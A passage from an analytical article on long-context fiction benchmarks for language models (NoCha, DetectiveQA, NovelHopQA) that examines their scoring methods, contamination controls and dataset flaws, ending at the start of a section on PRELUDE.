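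Zhang and Beheshti found much larger changes, but they compared pair accuracy with F1. In their test, F1 combines the share of real errors that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set without distinguishing faulty notes from correct ones. On one set of notes, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores. Ranking the models by average accuracy on faulty and correct notes gives the same top three as ranking them by pair accuracy.

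Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, explain why plain accuracy and pair accuracy usually rise and fall together. They calculate how many pairs a model would get entirely right if its correct answers were scattered at random, and the likely results fall in a narrow range. For GPT-4o's 946 correct labels, the average is about 363 of the 617 pairs, and 95% of the results are within about nine pairs of that. GPT-4o got 344. An equally accurate model with randomly placed mistakes would almost always get more pairs right, which is another sign that GPT-4o tended to label similar claims alike.

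Their method assumes all items are equally hard, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but it can distinguish models with similar scores on pairs. Two models from Gardner's experiments, one for grammar and one for reading comprehension, were consistent on 17.3% and 17.6% of their contrast sets. The grammar model's accuracy was 55.3%, while the reading model's was only 40.1%. So the grammar model got just one item right in many pairs, while the reading model tended to get both right or both wrong.

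### What a correct pair doesn't prove

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong in that spot, but a success doesn't show that it is right everywhere nearby. The same limit applies to NoCha, because each pair tests only one of the many false details a writer could have chosen.

Pairing also blocks only some shortcuts. It prevents a model from getting a pair right using only a cue that both claims share, such as a famous character's name, but not a cue in the detail that differs. If the false claim is usually the less plausible one, a model can label both correctly from general knowledge without understanding the book. The models' explanations in NoCha also showed that a model can reach the right label for a bad reason, which may happen on both claims of a pair.

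A failed pair doesn't show why the model failed either. The model may have missed the relevant scene, or found it and misjudged it. Zhang and Beheshti studied pairs of notes, one correct and one with an error, and looked at the evidence models cited when they flagged both. On one English set, the models cited the sentence with the error in about 70% of these cases, so they had often found the right place but still couldn't tell the faulty version from the correct one.

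Pairs also expose a model that always gives the same answer only if the two items need opposite answers. Jiang and Zhai pair two wordings of the same problem, so both have the same answer. For example, one says that Amy is in front of Bob and the other that Bob is behind Amy. This tests whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes. On the longest problems, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% on single versions and got both right in 56.8% of pairs. These figures look much like GPT-4o's on NoCha, but a model that always says "yes" would get both versions right in half of Jiang and Zhai's pairs if "yes" is the answer to half of the problems.

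### Showing both claims together

A simpler design would show the model both claims at once and ask which is true. Guessing would then score 50%, and a general tendency to accept or reject claims would not matter because the model has to choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim about a kindly ghost because it read the word "benevolent" too strictly. A model would probably make fewer such errors if the other claim were clearly worse.

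The NoCha counts give a baseline for such a test. Suppose GPT-4o chose according to its separate labels and flipped a coin for the 258 pairs in which it gave both claims the same label. It would get 344 + 129 = 473 of the 617 pairs right, or 76.7%. This equals its plain accuracy, because plain accuracy gives half credit for every pair with one correct label. In practice GPT-4o might do better, because comparing the claims would show it which detail to look up. In the pair from *The Tainted Cup*, for example, the only real difference is whether Nusis succeeds.

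That help is also the main objection to the design, because a reader checking a statement about a novel doesn't normally have a false version to compare it with. Showing two options also creates a bias towards one position. *SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, had Claude Opus choose which of two sets of evidence supported a claim. Opus chose correctly about 97% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order, they found a bias of about 15 points towards whichever set came first. Testers can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and giving credit only if the model is right both times. Always picking the first option then scores zero, and guessing independently each time scores 25%, as it does in NoCha.

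### The human comparison

Karpinska and colleagues report human accuracy of 97.4% on NoCha, based on the new readers' check of 152 single claims. This should be compared with GPT-4o's 76.7% accuracy on single claims, not its 55.8% accuracy on pairs.

Those claims form 76 pairs. The readers' four disagreements with the original labels could make four pairs count as wrong, if each fell in a different pair, or only two, if they fell two to a pair. Karpinska and colleagues report agreement on 72 of the 76 pairs (94.7%), but they describe only two pairs with disagreements, which would make it 74 (97.4%). The human lead is about 21 points on single claims and 39 to 42 points on pairs, depending on which count is right. Using the wrong human figure makes little difference here because people made so few mistakes. But for a group of readers who got 85% of single claims right, the pair score could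 be as low as 70%.

The check was small, and not every disagreement was a new reader's mistake. In one pair, the new reader confused how long a couple had been engaged with how long they had been together. In the other, about *The Great Gatsby*, the person who wrote the claims had confused the book with the film. The readers also worked in a spreadsheet, so they may have been able to see both claims of a pair and compare them, which the models couldn't do.

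## DetectiveQA: scoring the clues as well as the answer

A correct answer, or even a correct pair, doesn't show how the model reached it. For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues had to check the models' explanations by hand. *DETECTIVE QA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tries to automate this check by using detective novels, in which the detective usually explains at the end which clues led to the solution. That explanation serves as a reference for scoring the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

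### Stopping before the solution

DetectiveQA has 1,200 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, about classic detective novels. Xu and colleagues chose novels of the "orthodox" school, which treat the story as a logical puzzle and give readers the same evidence as the detective. For each question, they cut the novel off before the answer appears, so the model has to infer it. The remaining text averages 118,000 tokens but ranges from 5,000 to 363,000.

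Reading a 100,000-word novel takes about three and a half hours, so the researchers used language models to speed up the annotation. A model summarised each novel, extracted the detective's reasoning and noted which paragraphs contained the clues. Human annotators then wrote questions from this material and checked the clues against the text. As a result, they were unlikely to write questions about puzzles the model had overlooked.

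Three of the researchers checked the questions from ten novels prepared this way. They accepted 97% of the questions, 94% of the answers and 91% of the reference reasoning, so even a perfect reader might lose a few points.

### The disappearance of Miss Sainsbury Seale

One item asks why Miss Sainsbury Seale, a character in Agatha Christie's *One, Two, Buckle My Shoe*, has disappeared. The options are that she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped with someone, or suddenly lost her memory. The correct answer is that she met an untimely end, and the reference reasoning has five steps:

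| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| She didn't take her luggage | Paragraph 740 |
| She doesn't seem to have left voluntarily | Inference |
| She had a dinner date with a friend to play cards | Paragraph 734 |
| She would normally have been back at the hotel by then | Inference |
| She therefore met an untimely end | Inference |

Only two of the five steps are in the text, so the reader has to infer the other three. The two clues are six paragraphs apart, and the novel doesn't give the answer until paragraph 1202, which the model never sees. Across the benchmark, the reference reasoning averages 8.5 steps and ranges from 3 to 27.

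Someone who hadn't read the book would probably choose "met an untimely end", because people who vanish in murder mysteries are often dead. The clues count against elopement and a planned departure, but they don't rule out memory loss, since a woman who had lost her memory would also leave her luggage behind and miss a card game. The last step therefore relies partly on what tends to happen in this kind of novel. This is only one item, and it has fewer steps than average, so others may be harder to guess.

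### Counting the steps

Models have to explain their answers, and a model judge, GPT-4, compares each explanation with the reference steps:

step score = reference steps found in the explanation ÷ all reference steps

The benchmark reports the average over all questions. The step score is like retrieval recall, but it also counts inferences, which searching the text could not find.

To test the judge, the researchers graded 100 explanations themselves. GPT-4's decisions about whether a step was present matched theirs 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.91, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for three versions of ROUGE, the word-matching measure used for NarrativeQA. This is good agreement, but it only shows that GPT-4 applies the rules much as the researchers do, not that the rules measure reasoning well.

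The judge must accept steps that an explanation only implies, which is a questionable rule. It is sensible up to a point, since a model shouldn't have to state the obvious. But the last of the five steps in the Sainsbury Seale item is the answer itself, so a model that writes only "she was probably killed" has supplied one step. A generous judge might add a second, because a murdered woman didn't leave voluntarily, and the model would then get a step score of 40% without citing any clues from the book.

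The score also doesn't penalize false or irrelevant statements, so a model that lists every suspicious event in the novel could do better than one that picks out the two decisive clues. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) describes a newer mystery-fiction test that avoids this by limiting how many key sentences a model can submit. It also points out that DetectiveQA gives models a ready-made question. Someone reading a mystery for the first time has to notice that the luggage matters before anyone asks about it.

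### Many right answers, few steps

Xu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, both with the text and with only the title, author and question. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Answers, with text | Steps, with text | Answers, no text | Steps, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.95 | 37.33 | 23.43 | 16.22 |
| GPT-4 | 73.99 | 27.43 | 43.16 | 10.99 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 70.67 | 19.69 | 44.67 | 10.55 |
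| KimiChat | 64.13 | 27.79 | 45.07 | 9.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.75 | 21.16 | 40.58 | 9.09 |
| o1-mini | 60.83 | 23.80 | 41.67 | 11.64 |
| InternLM2 7B | 57.95 | 23.94 | 36.97 | 12.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.17 | 21.15 | 39.42 | 8.08 |

(Some questions are probably missing from the totals for Claude and GPT-4, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,200 gives 81.95% or 73.99%.)

Claude 3 Opus answered 82% of the questions correctly but supplied only 37% of the steps, or about three per question. Xu and colleagues conclude that models answer many questions without a perfect chain of reasoning. The models may have guessed or remembered the answers, or used clues they didn't write down.

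Random guessing can't explain much of the gap. If Claude had guessed randomly whenever it didn't know the answer, its score would mean that it knew 76% of the answers and guessed another 6% correctly. Memory and educated guesses could explain more. Qwen1.5 72B answered 71% of the questions correctly, even though its context window of 32,000 tokens could hold only about a quarter of the average text. Either many questions need only a small part of the book, or the model found answers in other ways.

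There are also good reasons to think that the step score underestimates what the models used. A fictional detective explains everything because readers want a full explanation, but a model that only has to justify its answer might mention the two or three strongest clues and stop. Other sound reasoning may also lead to the solution, but the judge gives credit only for the detective's. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, works through a problem in hidden text before it replies, so the judge may not have seen most of its reasoning.

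The step score is therefore a poor measure of how much of a mystery a model understood. The difference between the runs with and without the text is more informative. GPT-4's step score rose by 16 points with the text and Claude's by 21, so the models evidently took some clues from the book. But this doesn't show that the clues determined their answers, because a model that has memorized the murderer's identity can look for evidence afterwards.

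Testers could check whether a model relies on the clues by changing them. If Miss Sainsbury Seale had packed her luggage and cancelled the card game, a model that relied on those clues should be less confident that she was dead. Moharir and colleagues note that DetectiveQA uses published novels, which contain no controlled changes of this kind.

### How much the models know without the text

In the closed-book control, GPT-4 answered 43.16% of the questions correctly without the novel's text, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, that is equivalent to knowing 24% of the answers, compared with 65% when it had the text. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call contamination mild.

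DetectiveQA's main evidence is a "win rate", the share of questions on which a model's combined score for answer and reasoning was higher with the novel's text than without it. The rate was 84% for GPT-4 and 95% for Claude. But this comparison can easily miss contamination. A model that remembers who committed the murder can answer correctly in both runs. If the text lets it cite just one more clue, the run with the text scores higher, even though the model didn't need the book to find the murderer.

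DetectiveQA also argues that models with higher win rates tend to do better on the main test. That would probably be true regardless of how much the models remembered, because a model that scores higher with the text will usually beat its own closed-book score more often.

The 43% could have come from at least three sources:

- GPT-4 may have remembered the novel, or a summary that gives away the ending.
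- It may have known how detective stories usually go.
- The wrong options may have been easy to rule out.

The control can't tell these apart, because all three produce a correct answer when the text is missing.

Weak options could account for much of GPT-4's score. The annotation guidelines ask for four options with "a minimum of one distractor" (a tempting wrong answer), so an annotator could follow them and still write two options that nobody would choose. If GPT-4 could rule out two options on 73% of the questions and none on the rest, and guessed among the remaining options, it would score about 43% without remembering anything.

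The scores of the smaller models also suggest that memory isn't the main explanation. On NovelQA's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 27 points higher than InternLM2 7B without the books, probably because it remembered more about them. On DetectiveQA, the gap between the same models without the books was only six points, and Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, came within three points of GPT-4. Small models are unlikely to remember these novels nearly as well as GPT-4, but they may be just as able to guess that a missing person in a murder mystery is probably dead. The researchers may therefore be right that contamination was mild, though their win rates don't establish it.

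Claude's 23.43% is harder to interpret because it is slightly below chance, yet Claude had the highest closed-book step score of all the models. Perhaps it often declined to choose an option without seeing the text, which would count as wrong even if it knew something about the plot. If so, its closed-book score underestimates its knowledge, and its 95% win rate exaggerates what it gained from reading.

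A better control would change one thing at a time. Removing the title and author and renaming the characters would make memory less useful while leaving the genre and the options intact. Asking for free-form answers would remove any help from the options. Testers could also improve the wrong options by basing them on the novel's false leads, such as a suspect the police arrest by mistake, which would tempt a reader who missed the decisive clue.

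### Where models lose the clues

Llama 3.1 8B did 11 points worse with the text than without it. To find out why, Xu and colleagues mapped the clues that each model mentioned. As in a needle-in-a-haystack test, they counted each clue in the text as found if the model's explanation included it. They sorted the results by the length of the text and the clue's position in it.

Llama mentioned almost none of the clues once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens, although its context window was supposed to hold 128,000. The other models still mentioned a reasonable share at that length. DetectiveQA concludes that Llama's weakness is in handling long texts.

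This may be only part of the explanation. Llama and Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same overall step score (21.15% and 21.16%), yet Qwen answered more than twice as many questions correctly. Llama may have written useful explanations but often failed to name one of the four options, or it may have done well on the steps in shorter texts and on those that a model can infer without finding the clues.

The map is also harder to interpret than the results of an ordinary needle test, which uses the same needle at every position. In a novel, each position has different clues, and some are much more important than others. Clues are more common near the end of the supplied text. A blank area on the map means only that the model didn't mention the clues there. It may have found them but left them out as too minor.

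### Giving the model only the clues

In another run, the models received the clues from the text but not the rest of the novel or the detective's inferences. Xu and colleagues compared only the answers, because a model given the clues can easily repeat them in its explanation.

Every model missed some questions with the long text that it got right with the clues alone. Llama had many such cases, which fits its trouble with long inputs. ChatGLM3 6B, a small open model, got unusually many questions wrong both times, which suggests it struggled with the reasoning itself.

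DetectiveQA treats this as a comparison between long and short contexts, but the short text also leaves out the false clues. Much of the puzzle in a detective novel is telling the real clues from the false ones. A model that receives only the luggage and the card game no longer has to decide whether they matter more than a suspicious dentist or a forged letter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the false clues. Testers could measure this by giving the model a short text that contains both kinds.

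The models also got some questions right with the long text but wrong with the clues alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that removing most of the story made it harder to understand. Luck probably contributed too, since a model that guesses among four options both times will produce this result about 19% of the time (0.25 × 0.75).

### Newer scores, with and without the ending

Later papers have used DetectiveQA mostly to test new search methods, and their scores vary widely. In *Tree of Agents*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 of the English questions. They scored 56.0% and 55.7%, well below the 74% that the older GPT-4 got in the original paper. The models could answer "none" if they found no relevant information, and GPT-4o did so 14% of the time. Guessing on those questions would have added only three or four points, so the "none" answers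 explain little of the difference. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

*ComoRAG* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on a fifth of the stories. The model scored 30.7% when it received the text directly, cut off at 128,000 tokens, and 68.2% with a system that searched repeatedly and kept notes on what it found. Several small models scored higher than 30.7% in 2024 without any text, so that score probably reflects trouble with the long input more than the difficulty of the mysteries. *ComoRAG* hid the answer options during the search because an option that names a suspect would also reveal what to look for.

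*Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores. Its best system used Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, and scored 84.2% on the Chinese questions and 75.5% on the English ones. The same model scored 73.7% and 61.3% with only a summary of the book, and lower with three passages from an ordinary search.

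These results may not measure the same skill as the original test, because the text seems to have included the solution. *SitEmb-v1.5* (2025), a paper on a related search method, reports how often a search found the clues and how often it found the passage that "directly yields the answer". The second figure would be zero if the researchers had removed the solution. Li and colleagues use the same figures to compare search methods, so their system could probably find the solution too, and their summaries may have revealed it.

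With the ending left in, DetectiveQA becomes more like an ordinary search test, because finding the solution seems to have mattered more than finding the clues. *SitEmb-v1.5* compares two versions of its search method, each supplying three passages to the same model. One version found the solution passage for 42.5% of the questions and recovered 24.6% of the clues, and the model answered 73.2% correctly. The other recovered slightly more clues (26.9%) but found the solution less often (29.4%), and the model answered 66.5% correctly.

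Ou and Lapata removed the answer options in 2026 to stop models from exploiting them. On 596 questions, the larger of their two Qwen3 models scored 33.7% when given as much of the book as would fit, and 40.3% with their plot outline and scene search. A model that could answer 33.7% of the questions without options and guessed randomly on the rest would score about 50% with four options. Much smaller models scored around 60% in the original test, so the options probably help more than random guessing alone would.

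Some of the drop after removing them may come from the grading, though. Ou and Lapata instructed their judge to reject any answer broader or narrower than the reference. If the reference is "met an untimely end" and a model names the murderer and the method, a strict judge could mark the answer wrong for being too specific.

Newer models have also struggled with mysteries when they have to write their own answers. *MemGround* (2026) reports two sets of results on a detective game. In the better set, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 44.4% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 33.3%. Stronger models have since overtaken both, and the game differs too much from DetectiveQA to compare the results directly.

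## NovelHopQA: separating the length of the text from the number of facts to combine

A model may fail to solve a detective novel because the book is too long for it or because the solution depends on too many clues. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies these two difficulties separately. Its questions are meant to require one to four paragraphs of evidence, and each paragraph counts as one hop. The models read an excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens from the novel. A language model wrote all the questions, 1,000 for each number of hops.

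### How GPT-4o wrote the questions

Gupta and colleagues picked 100 English novels from Project Gutenberg and dropped the 17 that had fewer than 128,000 tokens. For each of the remaining 83, they ran an automatic procedure:

1. GPT-4o-mini names five "anchor" keywords, which are characters, places or objects central to the plot. Each must appear at least 50 times in the novel, or the program asks for another.
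2. The program splits the novel into paragraphs, discards any with fewer than 30 words, and picks one that contains an anchor. GPT-4o writes a question and answer about it. This is a one-hop question.
3. To add a hop, a model extracts a related keyword from the text chosen so far. The program picks a new paragraph that contains both the anchor and the related keyword, and GPT-4o writes a new question that should draw on all the paragraphs.
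4. The program repeats this for the third and fourth hops. If it can't find a suitable paragraph in seven attempts, it abandons the chain and starts again with another anchor.

The tested model receives a continuous excerpt that must contain all of the question's paragraphs. It reasons step by step and answers in its own words, and GPT-4.1 grades the answer.

This procedure is much faster than hiring readers. It produced about 48 questions per novel, while NoCha's readers ran out of good material after about 15 pairs. It also records which paragraphs each question came from, so every question has gold evidence.

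But GPT-4o never sees the novel, only the chosen paragraphs. They average 192 tokens for one-hop questions and 917 for four-hop questions, which is less than 1% of a 128,000-token excerpt. NarrativeQA's writers knew the outline of the whole plot but none of the details. GPT-4o has the details of a few paragraphs and, unless it remembers the book, no idea how they fit into the plot. None of its questions can be about how a character changes over the novel, except by accident. (The procedure does rely on memory at one point. GPT-4o-mini receives only the book's title, so it can name good keywords only for novels it already knows.)

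### Scores with and without the long text

Gupta and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. They also ran the models on the gold paragraphs alone. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Hops | Gold paragraphs only | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.10 | 86.73 | 83.71 | 81.99 |
| 2 | 93.72 | 80.48 | 77.18 | 74.14 |
| 3 | 93.38 | 78.13 | 75.66 | 72.66 |
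| 4 | 93.08 | 74.69 | 72.87 | 69.65 |

Another version of the paper includes a seventh model, which slightly lowers the averages for long texts. In that version, the average falls from 86.35% with one hop to 73.76% with four at 64,000 tokens, and from 81.73% to 68.90% at 128,000.

The best models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost the same scores. On four-hop questions with 128,000 tokens of text, o1 scored 78.80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.55%. The weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, scored 57.39%.

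With a long excerpt, going from one hop to four lowered scores by about 12 points, while doubling the excerpt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered them by only about five. Gupta and colleagues conclude that "deeper reasoning contributes more to failure than sheer length".

In the gold-paragraph test, where the models received only the paragraphs they needed, scores fell by just one point from one hop to four. The models could combine four paragraphs almost as well as they could understand one. So about 11 points of the 12-point drop that seems to come from harder reasoning appear only when the paragraphs are buried in a long text.

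Gupta and colleagues' comparison between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens also understates the effect of length, because most of the drop in scores happens by 64,000 tokens. On four-hop questions, the average fell by 18.4 points between the gold paragraphs and the 64,000-token excerpts, and by another 5.0 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Another benchmark, *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026), tested seven leading models on plot summaries, facts about the story's world and the time that passes in a novel, and none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

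The extra loss with more hops could have two causes. A model may fail to find one of the paragraphs, or it may find them all but combine them badly because of the surrounding text. Du and colleagues showed that the second can happen, as their models could recite the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Meng and Collier, in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, call the two causes recognition failure and synthesis failure, and try to separate them by directing a model's attention to chosen positions in the text. Testers could try the same here by giving a model the full excerpt and telling it where the gold paragraphs are. If its score returned to about 93%, the extra loss came from failing to find them.

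### How missed paragraphs add up

If a model finds any given paragraph with probability *r*, independently of the others, the probability that it finds all *H* of them is

*r* × *r* × … × *r* = *r*^*H*

If *r* is 0.9, the model finds all the evidence for 90% of one-hop questions, 81% of two-hop, 73% of three-hop and 66% of four-hop questions. Its score could therefore drop by about 24 percentage points from one-hop to four-hop questions without any weakness in reasoning.

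To compare this with the real scores, assume that a model can't answer unless it finds every paragraph, and that once it has them it does as well as it did with the gold paragraphs alone. Then

expected accuracy = gold-paragraph accuracy × *r*^*H*

The one-hop scores give us *r*. At 128,000 tokens it is 81.99 ÷ 94.10, or 0.87, and at 64,000 tokens it is 0.92. The formula then predicts the other scores:

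| Hops | 64,000 tokens, predicted (%) | Actual (%) | 128,000 tokens, predicted (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 73.1 | 78.1 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 69.7 |

Missed paragraphs are more than enough to explain the drop. The prediction is fairly close for two hops, but after that the real scores fall much more slowly than predicted. With four hops and 128,000 tokens, the models scored 16 points above the prediction.

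The gap is far bigger in the retrieval setting. In the seven-model version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues report that models given passages from a search step averaged 54.69% on one-hop questions and 43.82% on four-hop questions. The one-hop score implies that the search found the right paragraph about 58% of the time. If it found each of the four paragraphs needed for a four-hop question independently at that rate, the models should have answered only about 11% of those questions correctly, about a quarter of their actual score.

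So at least one of the assumptions is badly wrong. It may be independence, because all the paragraphs for a question contain the same anchor keyword and some come from the same scene, so a search that finds one is likely to find others. Questions with more hops also tend to mention more details, which gives a search, or a model reading the excerpt, more to match. And the models may not need all four paragraphs to answer a "four-hop" question.

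### Whether a four-hop question needs four paragraphs

The procedure guarantees that the paragraphs share keywords, but not that the facts in them depend on each other. In the made-up mystery of the locked desk, the card game matters because without it we'd think the sister still had the key. But two paragraphs that both mention Captain Ahab may be otherwise unrelated, and GPT-4o then has to invent a question that connects them.

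A possible three-hop question about *Moby-Dick* shows how this can go wrong. Gupta and colleagues print it on a sample of the form they gave to human checkers. In the first paragraph, the crew is among a herd of whales, and Queequeg pats their foreheads while Starbuck scratches their backs with his lance. In the second, Queequeg steers the boat and Starbuck stands in the bows. In the third, Ahab has himself hoisted up to look for the white whale, and Starbuck secures the rope. The question is why Starbuck, rather than Queequeg, was responsible for the rope.

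Only the third scene answers this question. In it, Ahab looks round the crew, pausing over Queequeg and two others, before he hands Starbuck the rope. The narrator calls this a strange choice, because Starbuck is the man who has dared to oppose him. A good reader would answer from that scene alone, and might be marked wrong if GPT-4o had made up a reason based on the scenes about patting whales and steering a boat.

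A question can also reveal its own hops. The paper illustrates the procedure with an apparently invented story about a woman who finds a map in an attic. A symbol on the map leads her to a statue containing a key, which opens a pedestal under an oak tree. The four-hop question is how she opened the pedestal using the map, the statue clues and the key. Someone who hasn't read the story can answer that she put the key in the lock. The reference answer retells all four steps, but the question already lists most of them.

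One of the paper's examples of a model's mistake has the same flaw. The question mentions that the river swelled, the frogs fell silent, the lanterns sputtered and the compasses spun, and then asks which four omens the villagers took as signs of a flood. The reference answer lists the same four. The model got it wrong by including a crimson sunset, but it could have answered correctly by copying the list from the question.

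### What the closed-book control rules out

Models do poorly on the real items without the text, so not many of those items can be like the flood question. Gupta and colleagues gave the six models 100 questions for each number of hops, with no text. The models answered 4% to 7% of the one-hop questions correctly and 1% of the four-hop questions. The scores were almost the same when the models received two unrelated paragraphs from *The Secret Garden*.

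These scores are very low for questions about public-domain novels, whereas GPT-4 correctly answered 34.3% of NovelQA's free-answer questions without the books. A question about a randomly chosen paragraph is probably much harder to answer from memory than one a literature student thought worth asking. The low scores are also good evidence that few questions in the real data give away their whole answer, unless the models often declined to answer.

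The control probably slightly understates how much the models remember about the novels, because they saw only the question, whereas NovelQA's closed-book prompts also named the novel. Without a title, a model might not know which book a question about "the captain" refers to, but it could remember more if it recognised the book from a long excerpt.

The control also can't show whether a question needs all of its paragraphs, because it removes them all at once. A better check would remove one gold paragraph at a time. If models still answered a four-hop question correctly with only three of its paragraphs, it wasn't a four-hop question. This check would take little compute because the evidence for each question is so short.

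Another safeguard is to require evidence from separate parts of the text. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which tests a memory system for writers of long fiction, includes 176 questions that each need evidence from at least two chapters, and 96 single-hop questions for comparison. The multi-hop questions weren't always harder. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered from a stored record of the story's current state, it got 35.8% of them right but only 17.7% of the single-hop ones. A label such as "two-hop" doesn't guarantee that a question is hard, because difficulty also depends a lot on which facts the question asks for and how the system stores them.

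### What the human checkers could see

Ten undergraduates each checked 260 questions, with more from the three-hop and four-hop groups. They rated how well each question matched its paragraphs on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of about 6.6. They also judged that about 95% of the questions in every group required the stated number of steps. This is a lot of checking for a benchmark of this size, and it makes it unlikely that most of the questions are nonsense.

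The evidence about hops is weaker than the evidence about the match. Checkers answered yes or no to "Is this a 3-hop question?", so they knew which answer the researchers expected. A checker who sees three paragraphs and a question that mentions something from each could easily say yes, even if one paragraph would be enough. Gupta and colleagues would have learned more by hiding the label and asking which paragraphs someone would need to answer the question. They could also have given some questions the wrong label to see whether the checkers noticed.

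The checkers also saw only the gold paragraphs, so they couldn't tell whether a question had a different correct answer elsewhere in the novel. For example, GPT-4o might read a paragraph in which a captain scolds his mate for losing a rope, and write a question asking why the captain is angry with the mate. The question has one answer in that paragraph, but in a 128,000-token excerpt the captain may be angry with the mate in six scenes. A model that answers from another scene is marked wrong, even though it has read the book correctly.

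This could account for some of the loss that looks like an effect of length, because longer excerpts would contain more of the rival scenes. The gold-paragraph run would not reveal the problem because it leaves those scenes out. The problem is probably worst for one-hop questions, which identify the scene with details from only one paragraph. That would also help explain why the four-hop scores are higher than we would predict from the one-hop scores. Testers could check for the problem by having people who know the novels re-mark some of the answers scored as wrong.

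### When a model writes the test

Most of the claims Claude wrote directly from whole books for CLIPPER contained errors. GPT-4o's task was easier because it worked from a few paragraphs, and the gold-paragraph scores of about 94% suggest that most of its answers follow from those paragraphs.

But GPT-4o wrote the questions, and it can only write questions about connections it detects. If it misses an irony in a paragraph, no question will test that irony, and other models that would also have missed it won't lose marks. The gold-paragraph scores are high and barely fall as hops are added, but this shows only that models can combine facts in the ways GPT-4o's questions require. A human writer might find four paragraphs that are much harder to combine.

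The benchmark may also favour OpenAI's models, because OpenAI models wrote the questions and graded the answers. Three of the six tested models were from OpenAI. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the scores show no obvious sign of bias. Given the gold paragraphs, GPT-4o averaged 95.25% on the questions it had written, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 96.45%.

### The filter that doesn't add up

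Gupta and colleagues used the gold-paragraph run to clean the dataset. They write that they discarded any question that any of the models missed. The numbers they report can't be the result of that rule:

| Hops | Questions removed | Missed by the weakest model | Missed by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 91 | 32 |
| 2 | 39 | 97 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 37 |
| 4 | 42 | 104 | 38 |

(The last two columns follow from the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,000 questions.)

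NovelHopQA removed 37 one-hop questions. Removing every question that any model missed would have eliminated at least 91, because Flash Lite alone got that many wrong. The rule can't have been to remove only the questions that every model missed either, because the best model missed only 32.

A rule in between would fit, such as removing questions that at least half of the models missed. It's also possible that the counts and the scores come from different runs. In the abstract of *NovelHopQA*, the conference version of the paper, Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that the filter ensures all questions are "genuinely answerable", but this doesn't resolve the mismatch. On their project page, they repeat the rule that one miss is enough to remove a question, yet still list 4,000 questions, when even the smaller number of removals would leave 3,842. They planned to release the models' answers,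 which would let others recount.

The mismatch doesn't affect the main comparison much. If the long-text scores come from the partly filtered set, each group still contains 54 to 62 questions that Flash Lite missed even with the gold paragraphs. These make up about 6% of each group, so they could explain only a small part of Flash Lite's errors with long excerpts. Their share also hardly changes with the number of hops.

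Applying the stated rule correctly could have caused a more serious problem, because it would keep only questions that every model can answer from the gold paragraphs. That would remove any question where combining the facts is the hard part, and every model would then score 100% with the gold paragraphs, regardless of the number of hops. The gold scores in the table above don't have this flaw because they were measured before the filtering. But a benchmark filtered this way is better suited to measuring how much a long text lowers a model's accuracy than to finding the limits of its reasoning.

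### Scores from late 2026

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest results, from tests that gave models whole novels instead of excerpts and used a Qwen3 model to grade the answers. GLM-5.3, an open model with a million-token context window, answered 75.8% of 426 questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%.

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-4o, which averaged 80% across the four groups with 128,000 tokens in 2025, but the two tests differ too much to compare. GPT-5.5 had an input limit of about 205,000 tokens, so Zhang, Hwang and colleagues had to cut the ends off longer novels, along with any evidence there. They also used a different grader and tested GPT-5.5 on at most 100 questions, too few for a precise score. The GLM-5.3 result is more reliable, and it suggests that NovelHopQA isn't yet solved, though faulty questions may account for some of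 the remaining errors.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to search novels and take notes, partly using NovelHopQA questions about other books. Its score on the NovelHopQA test questions rose from 29.1% to 72.8%, while GLM-5.3 scored 43.4% with the same search tools but no such training. On NovelQA, which wasn't part of the training, the small model gained 25 points, compared with 44 on NovelHopQA. Much of what it learned was therefore useful elsewhere, but some of the extra gain may come from learning how NovelHopQA's questions are made. A model that has learned to look for paragraphs sharing two keywords has a good way to find the gold evidence even if it can't follow the story.

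## PRELUDE: judging invented back-stories against the book

NovelHopQA's questions each come from a few paragraphs, so they can't test whether a model can judge if something fits the story as a whole. PRELUDE, which Yu and colleagues released in 2025, tests this. A model reads a short invented account of something a character did before the novel begins and decides whether it contradicts the book. The novel never describes the invented event, so no single sentence confirms it.

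### Five kinds of back-story

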